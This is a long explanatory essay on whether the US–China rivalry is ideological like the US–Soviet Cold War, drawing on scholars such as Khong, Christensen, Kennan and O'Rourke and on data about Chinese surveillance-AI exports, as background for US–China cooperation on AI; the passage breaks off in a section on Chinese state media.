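# Is the US–China rivalry ideological in the way the US–Soviet Cold War was, and what does the answer mean for cooperation on AI?

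## What does it mean to call the US–China rivalry a new Cold War?

The Cold War was the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. Each government led an alliance, held enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and promoted its own political and economic system as a model for the rest of the world. The two never went to war with each other, but millions of people died in wars involving their allies and clients.

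Many people now call the rivalry between the United States and China a new Cold War. The label spread after December 2017, when the first Trump administration's *National Security Strategy* classed China with Russia as a "revisionist" power, and it became more entrenched in the summer of 2020. *Cold War Lessons and Fallacies for US-China Relations Today*, by the political scientist Michael McFaul (2020), describes coordinated speeches that four senior American officials gave that summer. In one of them, the National Security Adviser described Xi Jinping, China's leader, as Stalin's successor. Chinese diplomats and scholars have accused Washington of a "Cold War mentality" ever since the Soviet Union collapsed. Thomas Christensen, who handled China policy at the State Department from 2006 to 2008, argues in *No New Cold War* (2020) that the charge was far-fetched for most of the time since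 the collapse, because American markets, investment and university places did more for China's growth than any other outside help.

The name "new Cold War" matters because people draw policy from it. An American who accepts it may call for containment, the strategy of limiting Soviet influence abroad, or for hotlines and treaties like those Washington and Moscow used to avoid nuclear war.

### A cold war and the Cold War

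The historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 whether the world was entering a new cold war, and answered "yes and no". Their opening paragraph, reproduced in RealClearWorld's *The New Cold War*, distinguishes a cold war, meaning any long hostile rivalry that stops short of direct war, from the Cold War, which happened once, between particular adversaries and over particular issues: the balance of power after the Second World War, a clash of ideologies, and an arms race. Rivalries of the first kind are "as old as history itself"; some led to war and some did not, and no law determines which. Brands and Gaddis think that none of the Cold War's issues looms as large now. They do see parallels, including a world that again has two leading powers and a sharper line between autocracies and democracies, but in a very different setting. The America in the World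 Consortium (AWC) quotes them as saying it is "no longer debatable" that Washington and Beijing are entering a cold war of their own, in the lower-case sense.

Separating the two senses of "cold war" resolves much of the disagreement. *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?*, a written debate at the Brookings Institution by Weiss, Jo and colleagues, sets out positions that sound opposed. Matthew Turpin, who worked on China in the first Trump White House, holds that a cold war already exists and that asking whether one is coming is a category error. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", wants Americans to avoid the phrase. Yet Nye grants that the two countries are in a cold war if the phrase means intense and prolonged competition, and Turpin grants that the US–Soviet Cold War of 1947 to 1991 had its own circumstances.

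The lower-case sense of "cold war" doesn't specify what the rivals are contending over. To understand that, one has to look at the historical Cold War feature by feature, starting with its dates.

| Year | US–Soviet confrontation | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Truman Doctrine | |
| 1949 | NATO; first Soviet atomic test | Founding of the People's Republic of China |
| 1950–53 | Korean War | Chinese and American troops fight in Korea |
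| 1955 | Warsaw Pact | |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | |
| 1963 | Hotline; Partial Test Ban Treaty | |
| 1972 | First strategic arms agreements | President Nixon visits Beijing |
| 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Full diplomatic relations |
| 1989 | Fall of the Berlin Wall | Killings around Tiananmen Square |
| 1991 | End of the Soviet Union | |
| 2001 | | China joins the World Trade Organization |
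| 2012 | | Xi Jinping becomes party leader |
| 2017 | | US strategy names China a revisionist power |
| 2018 | | Trade war begins |
| 2022 | | US export controls on advanced chips |
| 2026 | | Three Trump–Xi meetings on the year's calendar |

Communist China existed for more than forty years of the US–Soviet Cold War and changed sides during it. China sent soldiers to fight Americans in Korea, but some twenty years later, still under communist rule, it became what Brands and Gaddis call a tacit ally of the United States for the second half of the Cold War. So a difference of political systems did not by itself make the two countries enemies. Trade between them also grew from $2 billion in 1979 to $636 billion in 2017, according to Rehman, Auslin and colleagues (2018) in *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?* The American and Soviet economies never had comparable ties.

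### What an analogy does for the person who uses it

Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist in Singapore, has spent much of his career studying how leaders reason from history, especially in the American decisions to fight in Vietnam. *Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021) explains that a leader who turns to a precedent draws several conclusions from it at once: what kind of challenge this is, how high the stakes are, whether it would be wrong to stand aside, what to do, and how likely it is to work. The leader may never notice that the diagnosis, prediction and prescription are separate claims.

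Khong's example is Lyndon Johnson. While deciding whether to send a large army to Vietnam, Johnson wrote in a note to himself that giving in would be "another Munich", referring to the 1938 conference at which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison made the stakes seem enormous and retreat shameful. It also made force look promising, but only by assuming that a firm stand in 1938 would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not Munich, but failed to persuade him.

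The logical fault here is to assume that two things alike in one respect must be alike in another, a point Khong (2020) takes from the historian David Hackett Fischer in *美国、中国和冷战类比* ("The United States, China and the Cold War Analogy"). Khong still considers the Cold War the most "suggestive" precedent for the present rivalry, and he chooses that word carefully. He sees three major similarities. First, Asia has two dominant powers. An index by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, gave the United States 84.5 points out of 100 in 2019, China 75.9 and third-placed Japan 42.5. Second, the two governments stand for rival ideas of how to run a society. Third, each has the nuclear forces to make a full-scale war suicidal. Khong infers from the power balance and the clash of ideas that the rivalry will last for decades, and from the weapons that there is a limit to how violent it can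 become.

His own treatment of nuclear deterrence shows how an analogy can hold in one respect and fail in a closely related one. Both rivalries have deterrence, but the Cold War superpowers also had proxies, smaller allies who did much of the fighting, and many analysts believe this diverted violence away from a direct clash. Taiwan and the South China Sea, the most likely flashpoints in Asia today, have no such buffer. If fighting started there and the United States came in, American and Chinese forces would fight each other directly. We therefore can't infer from the nuclear peace of the Cold War that the rivalry with China will be safe.

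Khong prefers to test the Cold War analogy by its predictions. He argues that listing more similarities and differences cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows in advance which will prove decisive. Testing a policy analogy by results also has a precedent. In 1965 George Ball, a sceptic in Johnson's State Department, proposed fighting in Vietnam for three months and withdrawing if it went badly, but Johnson did not take up the proposal. If the Cold War is a good guide, the United States and China should compete for influence first in East Asia and later worldwide, and their competition should intensify and bring crises but stay short of war. Before the American election of 2020, Khong also named what would count against his view: an end to sanctions and economic separation, a friendly settlement over the telecoms company Huawei, and few crises.

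Economic separation, at least, continued. Patricia Kim, in the Brookings debate, describes "unprecedented export restrictions" on technology and a rush to cut China out of key supply chains. So the analogy has passed part of its test. Khong's predictions can support the claim that there is a cold war, but not that it is an ideological one, because all three would come out the same way if the two governments cared nothing about each other's political ideology and were fighting only over who comes first.

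### Which features made the Cold War what it was?

Christensen identifies three features of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union competed ideologically for the allegiance of third countries. The world economy split into blocs, groups of states that were each tied to one great power by alliance and trade and largely closed to the rival group. The two powers also led opposed alliance systems. He finds none of these features in the US–China rivalry, and he argues that the Cold War would have been far less violent if any one of them had been missing.

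The argument depends on geography. If Washington and Beijing each led an economically independent bloc with its own ideology, their rivalry would shift to land, along the borders between the blocs, as the US–Soviet rivalry did at the 38th parallel in Korea, at the 17th in Vietnam and in West Berlin. China could arm and train friendly parties there even if it could not send its own forces far from home. Without such blocs, the dangerous places are mostly at sea. Christensen draws on the political scientist Oystein Tunsjo, who expects more frequent clashes at sea, where no clear line divides the rivals, but thinks they would be much easier to contain than a land war in central Europe would have been. This interpretation of the absence of proxies is more reassuring than Khong's, but no crisis has yet shown which is right.

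Christensen adds that many states produced the Cold War together, so no American president can start one by declaring it. In his conclusion, which his South Korean publisher, the Asan Institute, put online, he names the two trends that would change his mind: Chinese efforts to prop up authoritarian rule and undermine democracy around the world, and a Chinese turn away from global supply chains. But Iskander Rehman, who introduced the 2018 roundtable, thinks observers tend to underestimate the ideological challenge from China, and Kori Schake, one of its contributors, defends the Cold War comparison because it gives Americans a sense of proportion about what they face.

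McFaul, who was Barack Obama's ambassador to Moscow, is impatient with the argument over definitions. He compares the two rivalries on four dimensions: power, ideology, interdependence (including multilateral institutions), and bilateral cooperation. For each, he lists similarities and differences, then Cold War successes to repeat and mistakes to avoid. On power, he sees two countries again well ahead of the rest. But China's economy is a much greater challenge than the Soviet Union's was, while its network of allies is far smaller, with North Korea its only formal military ally. In 2020 the United States spent 738 billion dollars on defence and China 178.2 billion, though McFaul warns that such totals leave out as much as they show.

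Christensen chose his features because they explain why the Cold War was so bloody, and they do that well, but he didn't intend them to explain why the two enemies sometimes reached agreements. McFaul's list is looser and doesn't lead to a single verdict, but it includes cooperation as a separate point of comparison, which makes it more useful for thinking about AI.

### Three things "ideological" can mean

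Both lists include ideology, but writers often mean different things by the word. Khong defines an ideology as a coherent set of ideas about political and economic organisation that guides a society towards its goals. By that definition the rivalry is plainly ideological, since American free markets and Chinese state-led capitalism are different sets of ideas. Christensen looks for a struggle over third countries and finds hardly any. In *The Struggle with China is not a Replay of the Cold War*, the retired American diplomat Chas Freeman denies that ideologies are at issue and sees a contest of "national self-images and ambitions" instead. That is close to what international relations scholars mean by a contest for status, the rank and recognition a state receives from other states.

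A mere difference of systems is too weak a standard, as the tacit alliance of the 1970s and 1980s shows. Three narrower questions do more work:

1. Does a government claim that its system is right for every country? A creed that makes this claim is a universalist ideology.
2. Does the government make a deliberate effort to install or spread its system abroad? That is ideological export.
3. Does the government believe that the rival's system endangers its own survival? That is a perception of ideological threat, and it can exist whether or not the rival intends any harm.

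A government can claim that its ideology applies to everyone without spending anything to spread it. It can also have no wish to spread its ideology and still fear for its survival. Turpin describes something like the second case in China. In this account, Americans believed that trade and exchange would reassure Beijing, but the party leadership saw them as infiltration, because courts, civic groups and limited government threaten the survival of a one-party state. Kim reports that Beijing defends its model as suited to China's own conditions and, except in Taiwan, does not try to force it on others. That is compatible with Turpin's account, but Kim also holds that the party can live with democracies elsewhere, so the two disagree about how much democracy threatens it.

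The distinction matters for diplomacy. Exporting an ideology brings two powers into conflict in other countries, but a power can stop doing it or promise to. If a government feels that its rival's political system threatens its survival, that is harder to resolve through negotiation, because the rival would have to change its system.

### Survival cooperation

Enemies can work together without settling any of this. Survival cooperation is cooperation between enemies that is limited to preventing a catastrophe that would hurt both. Its mildest form is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's capabilities. An arms control agreement goes further and limits what weapons or capabilities the parties may build, test or use, as the test-ban treaty of 1963 did. It usually needs verification, which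 is how each party checks that the other is complying.

The American and Soviet governments managed both forms and avoided a nuclear war. *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*, an analysis from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), warns that people who infer from this that Washington and Beijing can do the same risk overconfidence. The dispute over Cuba nearly led to nuclear war in 1962 but then eased, whereas Taiwan has stayed contentious for decades and matters far more to Beijing than Cuba ever did to Moscow. According to USIP, Chinese leaders are already convinced that they can contain an escalating crisis.

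The argument about AI has the same form. The United States and the Soviet Union were divided by ideology and had almost no trade to lose, yet they cooperated to avoid a shared catastrophe. The United States and China trade extensively and, on Christensen's view, are not fighting over which ideology the world should adopt, so they ought to find it easier to cooperate against a catastrophe from AI. The two governments have taken first steps toward such cooperation in 2026. But Fischer's rule applies here as much as it did to Munich. The inference holds only if whatever made the US–Soviet bargains possible is present again, and it is not obvious what that was. Ideology may have been an obstacle that the two sides overcame, in which case a milder ideological quarrel should make cooperation easier. But the bargains may also have depended on conditions that have since disappeared, such as separate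 economies and a weapon whose effects nobody could doubt.

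## How ideological was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union?

Christensen's case against calling the rivalry with China a new Cold War works only if the first one was a struggle over ideology. If the US–Soviet Cold War was an ordinary contest for power between the two strongest states left in 1945, and the talk of freedom and socialism was only rhetoric, then the absence of an ideological struggle with China would not be a difference between the two rivalries.

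Officials on both sides left plenty of evidence about how ideological the rivalry was, because they wrote down what they thought it was about, sometimes for the public and sometimes in secret.

### Two creeds with no borders

In March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey. Communist-led guerrillas were fighting the Greek government, and Britain could no longer afford to support either country. Part of Truman's argument was strategic: if Greece fell, neighbouring Turkey would be in danger and disorder might spread through the Middle East. But Truman (1947) also set out a much broader principle, now called the *Truman Doctrine*. He told Congress that nearly every nation had to choose between two ways of life, one based on the will of the majority, with free elections and personal liberty, and the other on a minority that ruled by terror. He never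 named the Soviet Union. He also conceded that the Greek government had made mistakes, and he asked for money for Turkey without calling it a democracy. From the beginning, the United States gave aid in the name of freedom to countries that were not fully free, provided they were on its side.

The Soviet claim was older and more explicit. Lenin expected that workers who took power in one country would rise against the rest of the capitalist world and draw the oppressed classes of other countries to their side. The American diplomat George Kennan quoted that prediction in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) to show what the Soviet leaders had believed when they came to power. He thought they had officially given up none of it.

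Six months after Truman's address, Andrei Zhdanov, a member of Stalin's Politburo, spoke at the meeting in Poland where European communist parties founded the Cominform, a bureau for coordinating them. His *Report on the international situation to the Cominform* (Zhdanov, 1947) divided the world into an imperialist camp led by the United States and an anti-imperialist, democratic camp built around the Soviet Union, which he credited with "a new and superior social system". He listed Turkey, Greece and China, then still under its Nationalist government, as supporters of the imperialist camp. He described Vietnam and Indonesia as associated with the Soviet camp, and India, Egypt and Syria as sympathetic to it.

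Yet Zhdanov ended by telling the delegates that the two systems would coexist for a long time and that the Soviet Union could cooperate with any country that kept its promises. This may have been propaganda, but it was consistent with Soviet ideology. Kennan thought the ideology itself made the Soviets patient. If capitalism was bound to fall, there was no hurry, and a communist who endangered the Soviet Union for the sake of a premature revolution abroad was betraying the cause. He based the policy of containment on this patience, expecting a government with no timetable to give way when it met enough force, more readily than Napoleon or Hitler had, and then to press somewhere else.

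So both governments held a universalist ideology, and at least on the Soviet side it was compatible with a good deal of caution.

### Spreading the creed

Lenin's government founded the Communist International (Comintern) in Moscow in 1919 to organise revolution in other countries. Parties that wanted to join had to accept its executive's decisions as binding and to support the Soviet republics. This was a clear case of ideological export. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, when he needed his British and American allies against Germany. But Kennan (1946), in his "Long Telegram" from Moscow to Washington, was convinced that the leading communists of other countries still worked together as "a concealed Comintern". He expected them to operate through trade unions, youth leagues, women's organisations and even churches. By the end of 1948, communist parties with Soviet backing held power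 across eastern Europe, from Poland to Bulgaria, and were rebuilding those countries on the Soviet pattern.

The end of the European empires gave Moscow more places to seek influence. In January 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, told Soviet party officials that communists should oppose world wars, which would kill hundreds of millions of people, and local wars between states, which could grow into world wars. But he said that wars of national liberation, such as the Algerians' war against France, were just and inevitable, and that the Soviet bloc would help the people who fought them.

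The CIA analysed the speech at once. Its *Current Intelligence Weekly Review* concluded that Moscow would pursue a more aggressive programme in the colonial world, but noted that Khrushchev avoided saying whether he would risk a military clash with the West over it. Khrushchev was also courting nationalist leaders such as India's Nehru and Egypt's Nasser, even when this meant sacrificing the communist parties in their countries. Moscow was therefore seeking influence as well as converts to communism.

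American officials had their own programme. In 1950 Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning, was the main author of a secret strategy paper for Truman, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (Nitze 1950). The paper argued that, besides checking the Soviet Union, the United States had to take on world leadership, show by example that freedom was the better idea, and use means short of war to "hasten the decay of the Soviet system".

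Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) catalogues American attempts to replace foreign leaders between 1947 and 1989. She classed an operation as covert if Washington tried to hide its role and as overt if it acted openly. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, gives her totals as 64 covert operations and six overt ones. Only 39 per cent of the covert attempts removed the leader they targeted. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into a militarised dispute with the United States afterwards, and even successful attempts did not make such disputes less common over the following decade.

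O'Rourke thinks security, rather than ideology, explains Washington's 70 attempts at regime change in 43 years. In her account, Washington considered acting when another government's policies persistently diverged from American wishes and a plausible replacement was available in that country. Some operations, which she calls hegemonic, aimed only to keep a subordinate government subordinate. Covert action worked best against weak states that were both democracies and American allies, and a country whose main purpose was to spread democracy would not have overthrown such governments.

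Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, found a weak point in the argument. As a realist, O'Rourke expects a state's behaviour to depend more on its position among other states than on its domestic politics. But then a new leader would face the same pressures as the old one, and nobody would gain much by installing him. American officials evidently believed that it mattered who governed in Guatemala or Iran. They needn't have wanted to spread democracy, since a friendly dictator would often do. But their belief did make the domestic politics of small countries part of the conflict, which is hard to explain with a theory that deals only in the balance of military strength.

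In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, Levin (2016) counted a milder form of interference by both sides. An intervention counted only if a government deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election, through an act that carried significant costs for itself or the target. Paying for a campaign or publicly threatening to cut off aid qualifies, but praising a candidate does not. In 1969, for instance, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to the party of Thailand's military rulers. Levin found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. The two powers interfered in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national executives in that period.

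These totals include nine years after the Soviet collapse. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, has since extended the data to 2014 and searched the earlier years again for missed cases, which raised the number of interventions by 37.4 per cent. More importantly, the ratio of 81 to 36 doesn't show that Washington meddled twice as much as Moscow, because Levin could only count interference where a competitive election took place, and the Soviet Union's most thorough interventions in eastern Europe ended competitive elections there. O'Rourke counted only American operations.

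Together, the counts suggest that the two countries differed in how far they exported their ideologies. The Soviet Union installed its own system where its army was present. The United States interfered at least as widely, but it was much less particular about what kind of government resulted.

### Fear of the other system

In 1946 Kennan traced the Kremlin's view of the world to an old Russian insecurity, but he also warned against underrating Marxist dogma. Russia's rulers, he wrote, had always sensed that their form of government was archaic and could not bear comparison with the West, so they feared what would happen if their subjects learned about life abroad. He called Marxism the "fig leaf" that covered this insecurity, and people quote him more often than any other writer to show that Soviet ideology was decoration. But he wrote in the same passage that dogma mattered, because without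 it the Soviet leaders would have been, in their own eyes as well as history's, merely the latest in a long line of cruel Russian rulers.

A year later he added an explanation. While capitalists remained inside Russia, the party could justify its dictatorship by pointing to them. Once it had announced their destruction, it needed enemies abroad. Stalin had argued as early as 1924 that the army and the secret police must stay as long as capitalist states surrounded the country. On this account, the Soviet government would have kept describing the West as a mortal danger whatever the West did, because its authority at home depended on that claim.

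Nitze thought that the Kremlin could not tolerate free societies and saw even the mildest of them as a "subversive influence." He also thought that the Soviet value system was more irreconcilable with the American one, and more set on destroying it, than any other. The communist parties that met in Poland had already accused Washington of seeking world hegemony and the destruction of democracy, in a declaration reprinted in *The Founding of the Cominform*. Each government perceived an ideological threat and believed the other's professed fear was a pretext.

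These documents may exaggerate the role of ideology, because Truman and Nitze had a reason to describe the enemy as fanatical. Truman was asking a reluctant Congress for money, and Nitze was arguing for rearmament. The request for the armed services was less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950, and the figure for 1951 was over $60 billion, though the Korean War did more than NSC-68 to cause the increase. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State who commissioned NSC-68, admitted in his memoirs that it might have made its points "clearer than truth". But NSC-68 was secret and Kennan's telegram was a confidential report to his own department, so neither was written for the public.

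Nitze treated ideology as only part of the explanation. In a passage reproduced on the teaching site Investigating U.S. History, he gave two reasons why the world had changed. First, the defeat of Germany and Japan and the decline of the British and French empires had left power concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union. Second, the Soviet Union, unlike earlier states that had tried to dominate, had a "fanatic faith". Historians and political scientists have argued ever since over which mattered more.

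### Would they have clashed anyway?

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist of the Cold War years, thought the distribution of power was enough to explain the rivalry. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) argues that states have to look after their own safety because no authority stands above them. When two states are far stronger than all the others, each is the only serious danger to the other, so they will be rivals whatever they believe. Waltz used the Bolsheviks to illustrate how the international system pushes new states to behave like existing ones. They came to power with contempt for diplomacy but were practising it in the usual way within a few years.

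Odd Arne Westad's *The Global Cold War* (2005) argues that Washington and Moscow both saw themselves as heirs to European modernity but held rival versions of it. Each needed its version to succeed in the new states of Africa and Asia, Westad argues, to prove that it was universal. This explains why a cautious great power would spend money and prestige on Angola or Ethiopia, which Waltz's theory leaves obscure. Soviet concern about Germany is easier to explain without ideology, because any Russian government would have cared who controlled a country that had invaded Russia twice in thirty years.

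In a 1999 article on ideology in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, Nigel Gould-Davies argued that an ideology can determine what a government wants while leaving it free to be patient and opportunistic about how to get it. He thought realists who made the common argument that Soviet leaders were too prudent, and too willing to make deals, to have taken their ideology seriously were confusing ends with means. Kennan had seen the Kremlin in much the same way as Gould-Davies.

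Eastern Europe is a reasonable place to test this. If Stalin had wanted only security, he might have settled for neighbours that kept their own institutions and deferred to him in foreign policy, roughly as he did in Finland. But in Poland and Hungary he insisted on one-party rule and a planned economy. A realist can answer that Poland lay on the invasion route from Germany and that Stalin trusted only governments that could not survive without him. That is fair, but it implies that he judged a government's reliability by its political system. A weakness of Gould-Davies's position is that if both boldness and caution are consistent with ideological aims, it is difficult to say what Soviet behaviour would be evidence against them.

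Sergey Radchenko's *To Run the World* (2024), a history of the Cold War from the Kremlin's perspective, argues that the Soviet leaders' central motive was status. They wanted recognition, above all from Washington, as the Americans' equals, but they also wanted revolutionaries everywhere to recognise them as the leaders of world revolution. These ambitions repeatedly conflicted, because the deals that won respect in Washington looked like betrayal to militants elsewhere. The pursuit of status need not depend on ideology, but part of the status Soviet leaders sought was leadership of an ideological movement.

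### When communists fell out

In his 1946 telegram, Kennan listed the Yugoslav government and the Chinese Communists among the foreign governments and movements willing to serve Soviet purposes. Moscow broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, and by the early 1960s it was openly at odds with China. Both breaks suggest that ideology did not determine alliances.

Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, was an orthodox communist and in some ways more zealous than Stalin. He was helping the Greek guerrillas when Stalin had come to think them a liability. The two leaders quarreled over who gave the orders. Tito made plans for the Balkans without clearing them with Moscow, and he resisted Soviet efforts to gain influence in his army and police. In June 1948 the Cominform expelled his party. The United States soon began sending Yugoslavia economic aid, and later weapons, although it remained a communist dictatorship.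 O'Rourke's case studies also show Washington favoring Yugoslavia, since it attempted regime change in Albania and Ukraine in those years but not in Yugoslavia.

Waltz's theory explains most of this episode, since a small state was defending its independence against a large neighbour and found help from the neighbour's rival. It doesn't explain why the hostility was so intense that Stalin's followers across eastern Europe hunted for "Titoists" in their own parties and put some of them to death. Kennan's 1947 article helps explain this hostility. He argued that the Soviet system rested on the infallibility of the party leadership, which had to be the only source of truth. Moscow could bully or bribe a disobedient ally back into line, but a successful communist government outside its control was lasting evidence that the leadership was not infallible.

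The Soviet split with China was more about doctrine. According to the CIA's review of Khrushchev's 1961 speech, Beijing wanted a much more militant programme than Moscow did. The Chinese played down the danger that local wars would spread. They wanted less Soviet aid for leaders such as Nehru and more effort to bring them down, and they saw revolutionary opportunities in western Europe, where Khrushchev advised long preparation. The two governments would not have argued over these questions if neither had wanted to spread communism.

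Even so, the CIA's analysts identified discipline as the underlying issue. Moscow had tried to get all the communist parties to adopt its policy of coexistence with the West as a common "general line", which would have bound the Chinese as well, and Beijing refused. Khrushchev assured the other parties that all were equal and that the Soviet party was not the centre of the movement, but then advised them, in effect, to get rid of members who sympathised with Beijing. He reportedly told a meeting in the Kremlin that the Chinese leaders were "stupid" but that an agreement with them was necessary. No agreement lasted, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

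Radchenko's explanation fits this quarrel better than the others because so much of the quarrel was about rank. But the two sides were competing for first place in a world revolutionary movement, and only governments that believed in the movement, or needed others to believe in it, would have fought so hard over that. A universalist ideology claims one truth for everybody, and two governments can't both have the final say on what it is, so the ideology that helped make communist states allies also made them enemies.

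In February 1972, Richard Nixon flew to Beijing. Mao's China was far more revolutionary than China is today. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies in the party and in society, was in its sixth year, and China was arming North Vietnam against the United States. In the communiqué that ended the visit, the Chinese side declared that people everywhere wanted revolution. But neither side asked the other to change its political system, and both said that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that they opposed any other country that did, meaning the Soviet Union.

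A shared and nearer enemy outweighed even this ideological difference. But the timing suggests that power was not all that mattered. The CIA described the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing in detail in early 1961, but no American president acted on it in this way until eleven years later. The Vietnam War and the dispute over Taiwan explain some of the delay. So does American politicians' habit, since 1949, of treating communist China as a government that no decent country should recognise. Nixon could break with that habit partly because his record as an anti-communist protected him politically.

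The US–Soviet Cold War would probably have happened in some form even without opposing ideologies, because two victorious powers were facing each other across a ruined Germany. Without those ideologies, it would more likely have stayed a contest over Europe and the balance of arms, though this can't be proved. Ideology gave each government a stake in how distant countries were governed, and much of the killing took place in those countries. It did not decide every alliance, and both governments could still be patient and strike bargains. A comparison with China therefore has to start with whether Beijing cares what political system third countries adopt.

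## Does China try to spread its political system abroad?

China tried to spread its political system abroad under Mao Zedong. In the 1960s and early 1970s, it trained and armed communist guerrillas in Burma, Malaysia and Thailand. It did this while officially holding to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Premier Zhou Enlai had agreed with India in 1954 and which include non-interference in other countries' internal affairs. Deng Xiaoping wound down the support after 1978 because he wanted to trade with the governments the guerrillas were fighting. Chinese diplomats still cite the Five Principles, but their predecessors did so while China was arming rebels, so these assurances have to be checked against what China does.

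### What Beijing says

In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the path, theory, system and culture of Chinese socialism were blazing a trail for other developing countries. According to the state weekly Beijing Review, he called this "a new option" for nations that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. In a summary, China's cabinet, the State Council (2017), described China as showing them "the way to modernization". Some Western analysts took this to mean that China intended to challenge liberal democracy everywhere. But about six weeks later Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it.

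He may have meant both. A government can hope others will copy it without forcing them to, and Xi attached no conditions to his offer, whereas parties that joined Lenin's Comintern had to obey its executive. Still, the political system was one of the four things Xi listed, so he was promoting more than railways and export zones.

The Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi launched in March 2023, is the fullest official statement on the subject. According to CGTN (2023), China's international state broadcaster, Xi named peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as aspirations that all peoples share, but denied that one country may decide for another what those words mean. The initiative therefore isn't quite the rejection of universal values that people often describe. The official text, China Diplomacy's *Global Civilization Initiative*, calls on governments to refrain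 from "imposing their own values or models on others". This allows the party to call its own rule a "whole process democracy".

Chinese commentary is blunter about the initiative's target. According to a summary from Tsinghua SPPM, a public policy school in Beijing, the initiative opposes those who stir up division "in the name of democracy". An article in China Daily calls the idea of a universal civilisation an illusion and holds that no value should stand above others. Beijing has kept up the campaign. A document on the website of NUDT (2026), a Chinese military university, still presents the initiative as China's proposal for advancing human civilisation.

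### Lessons for ruling parties

The Chinese Communist Party has its own foreign service, the International Department, which deals with political parties in other countries. In *The Struggle for Minds and Influence* (2020), Christine Hackenesch and Julia Bader studied its contacts from the early 2000s onwards. They found that the party had expanded these contacts under Xi and increasingly used them to pass on its experience of economic modernisation and one-party rule.

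The best-known example is the Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania, which opened in 2022. The Chinese Communist Party paid for it, at a reported cost of about $40 million. The school trains officials from the ruling parties of Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe, which led their countries' liberation movements and have governed ever since. The news site Axios reported in 2023 that Chinese instructors there taught that a ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. That principle is central to China's own political system, and teaching it to officials of foreign ruling parties is the closest Beijing comes to exporting its ideology outside the territory it claims.

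It is unclear how much difference the teaching makes. All six parties were in power long before the school existed, and several had learned about party discipline from Moscow or Beijing decades earlier. South Africa's African National Congress lost its majority in 2024, accepted the result and formed a coalition with its main rival. Tanzania's ruling party went into the 2025 election with the main opposition party excluded and its leader on trial for treason, and the authorities declared the president re-elected with about 98 per cent of the vote. Both parties send people to the school, so attendance alone predicts very little about how a party will handle an election.

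McFaul sees a striking parallel between this kind of party training and Soviet methods, but he also points out that the programmes aren't restricted to communist or even socialist parties. This suggests that China wants friends in office, whatever they believe, more than it wants converts.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology

A government can buy surveillance cameras from a Chinese company without admiring the Chinese Communist Party. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out who buys such equipment and when. No customs category exists for facial recognition software, so they built their own record of deals. They searched the sources cited in a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, along with company websites, news coverage and a financial database of surveillance AI firms. Software picked out possible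 deals, and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215.

China's lead in that count is modest, but it looks larger when compared with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics. China sells those products to about as many countries as the size of its economy and its distance from buyers would predict, but it sells surveillance AI to far more countries than predicted. The study also groups buyers by a standard democracy score. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

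| Average number of surveillance AI deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. But once the researchers allowed for wealth and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to a weak democracy or an autocracy than to a strong democracy. They found no such difference in American sales. Surveillance AI was also the only advanced technology that China sold disproportionately to undemocratic governments.

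Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand. They did not buy more of China's other advanced goods in those years, and strong democracies showed no similar pattern. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't prove that surveillance AI caused the decline, since a government frightened by unrest may both buy the technology and harass the opposition.

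The study's evidence is mostly about supply and demand, although its title suggests ideological export. Chinese police forces bought facial recognition to suppress unrest at home. The firms that won the contracts gained access to government data, and with better products they became more likely to sell abroad. The tilt towards undemocratic buyers barely changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for Chinese aid, so it does not simply follow where Beijing was already spending money. The Chinese state subsidises its AI companies and wants them to lead the world. All of this could happen without anyone in Beijing caring how Uganda or Laos is governed. The trade may still help autocrats stay in power, and the seller's motive hardly matters to the people living under them. The motive does affect the comparison with the Soviet Union, because a commercial seller will also supply democracies, as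 China does with many of them, and has no reason to overthrow a government that doesn't buy.

### Can Chinese state media win people over?

Beijing deliberately tries to persuade foreign audiences. It spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on CGTN, which broadcasts in seven languages, according to Stanford CISAC's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*. Many Western observers assumed that the money was wasted.

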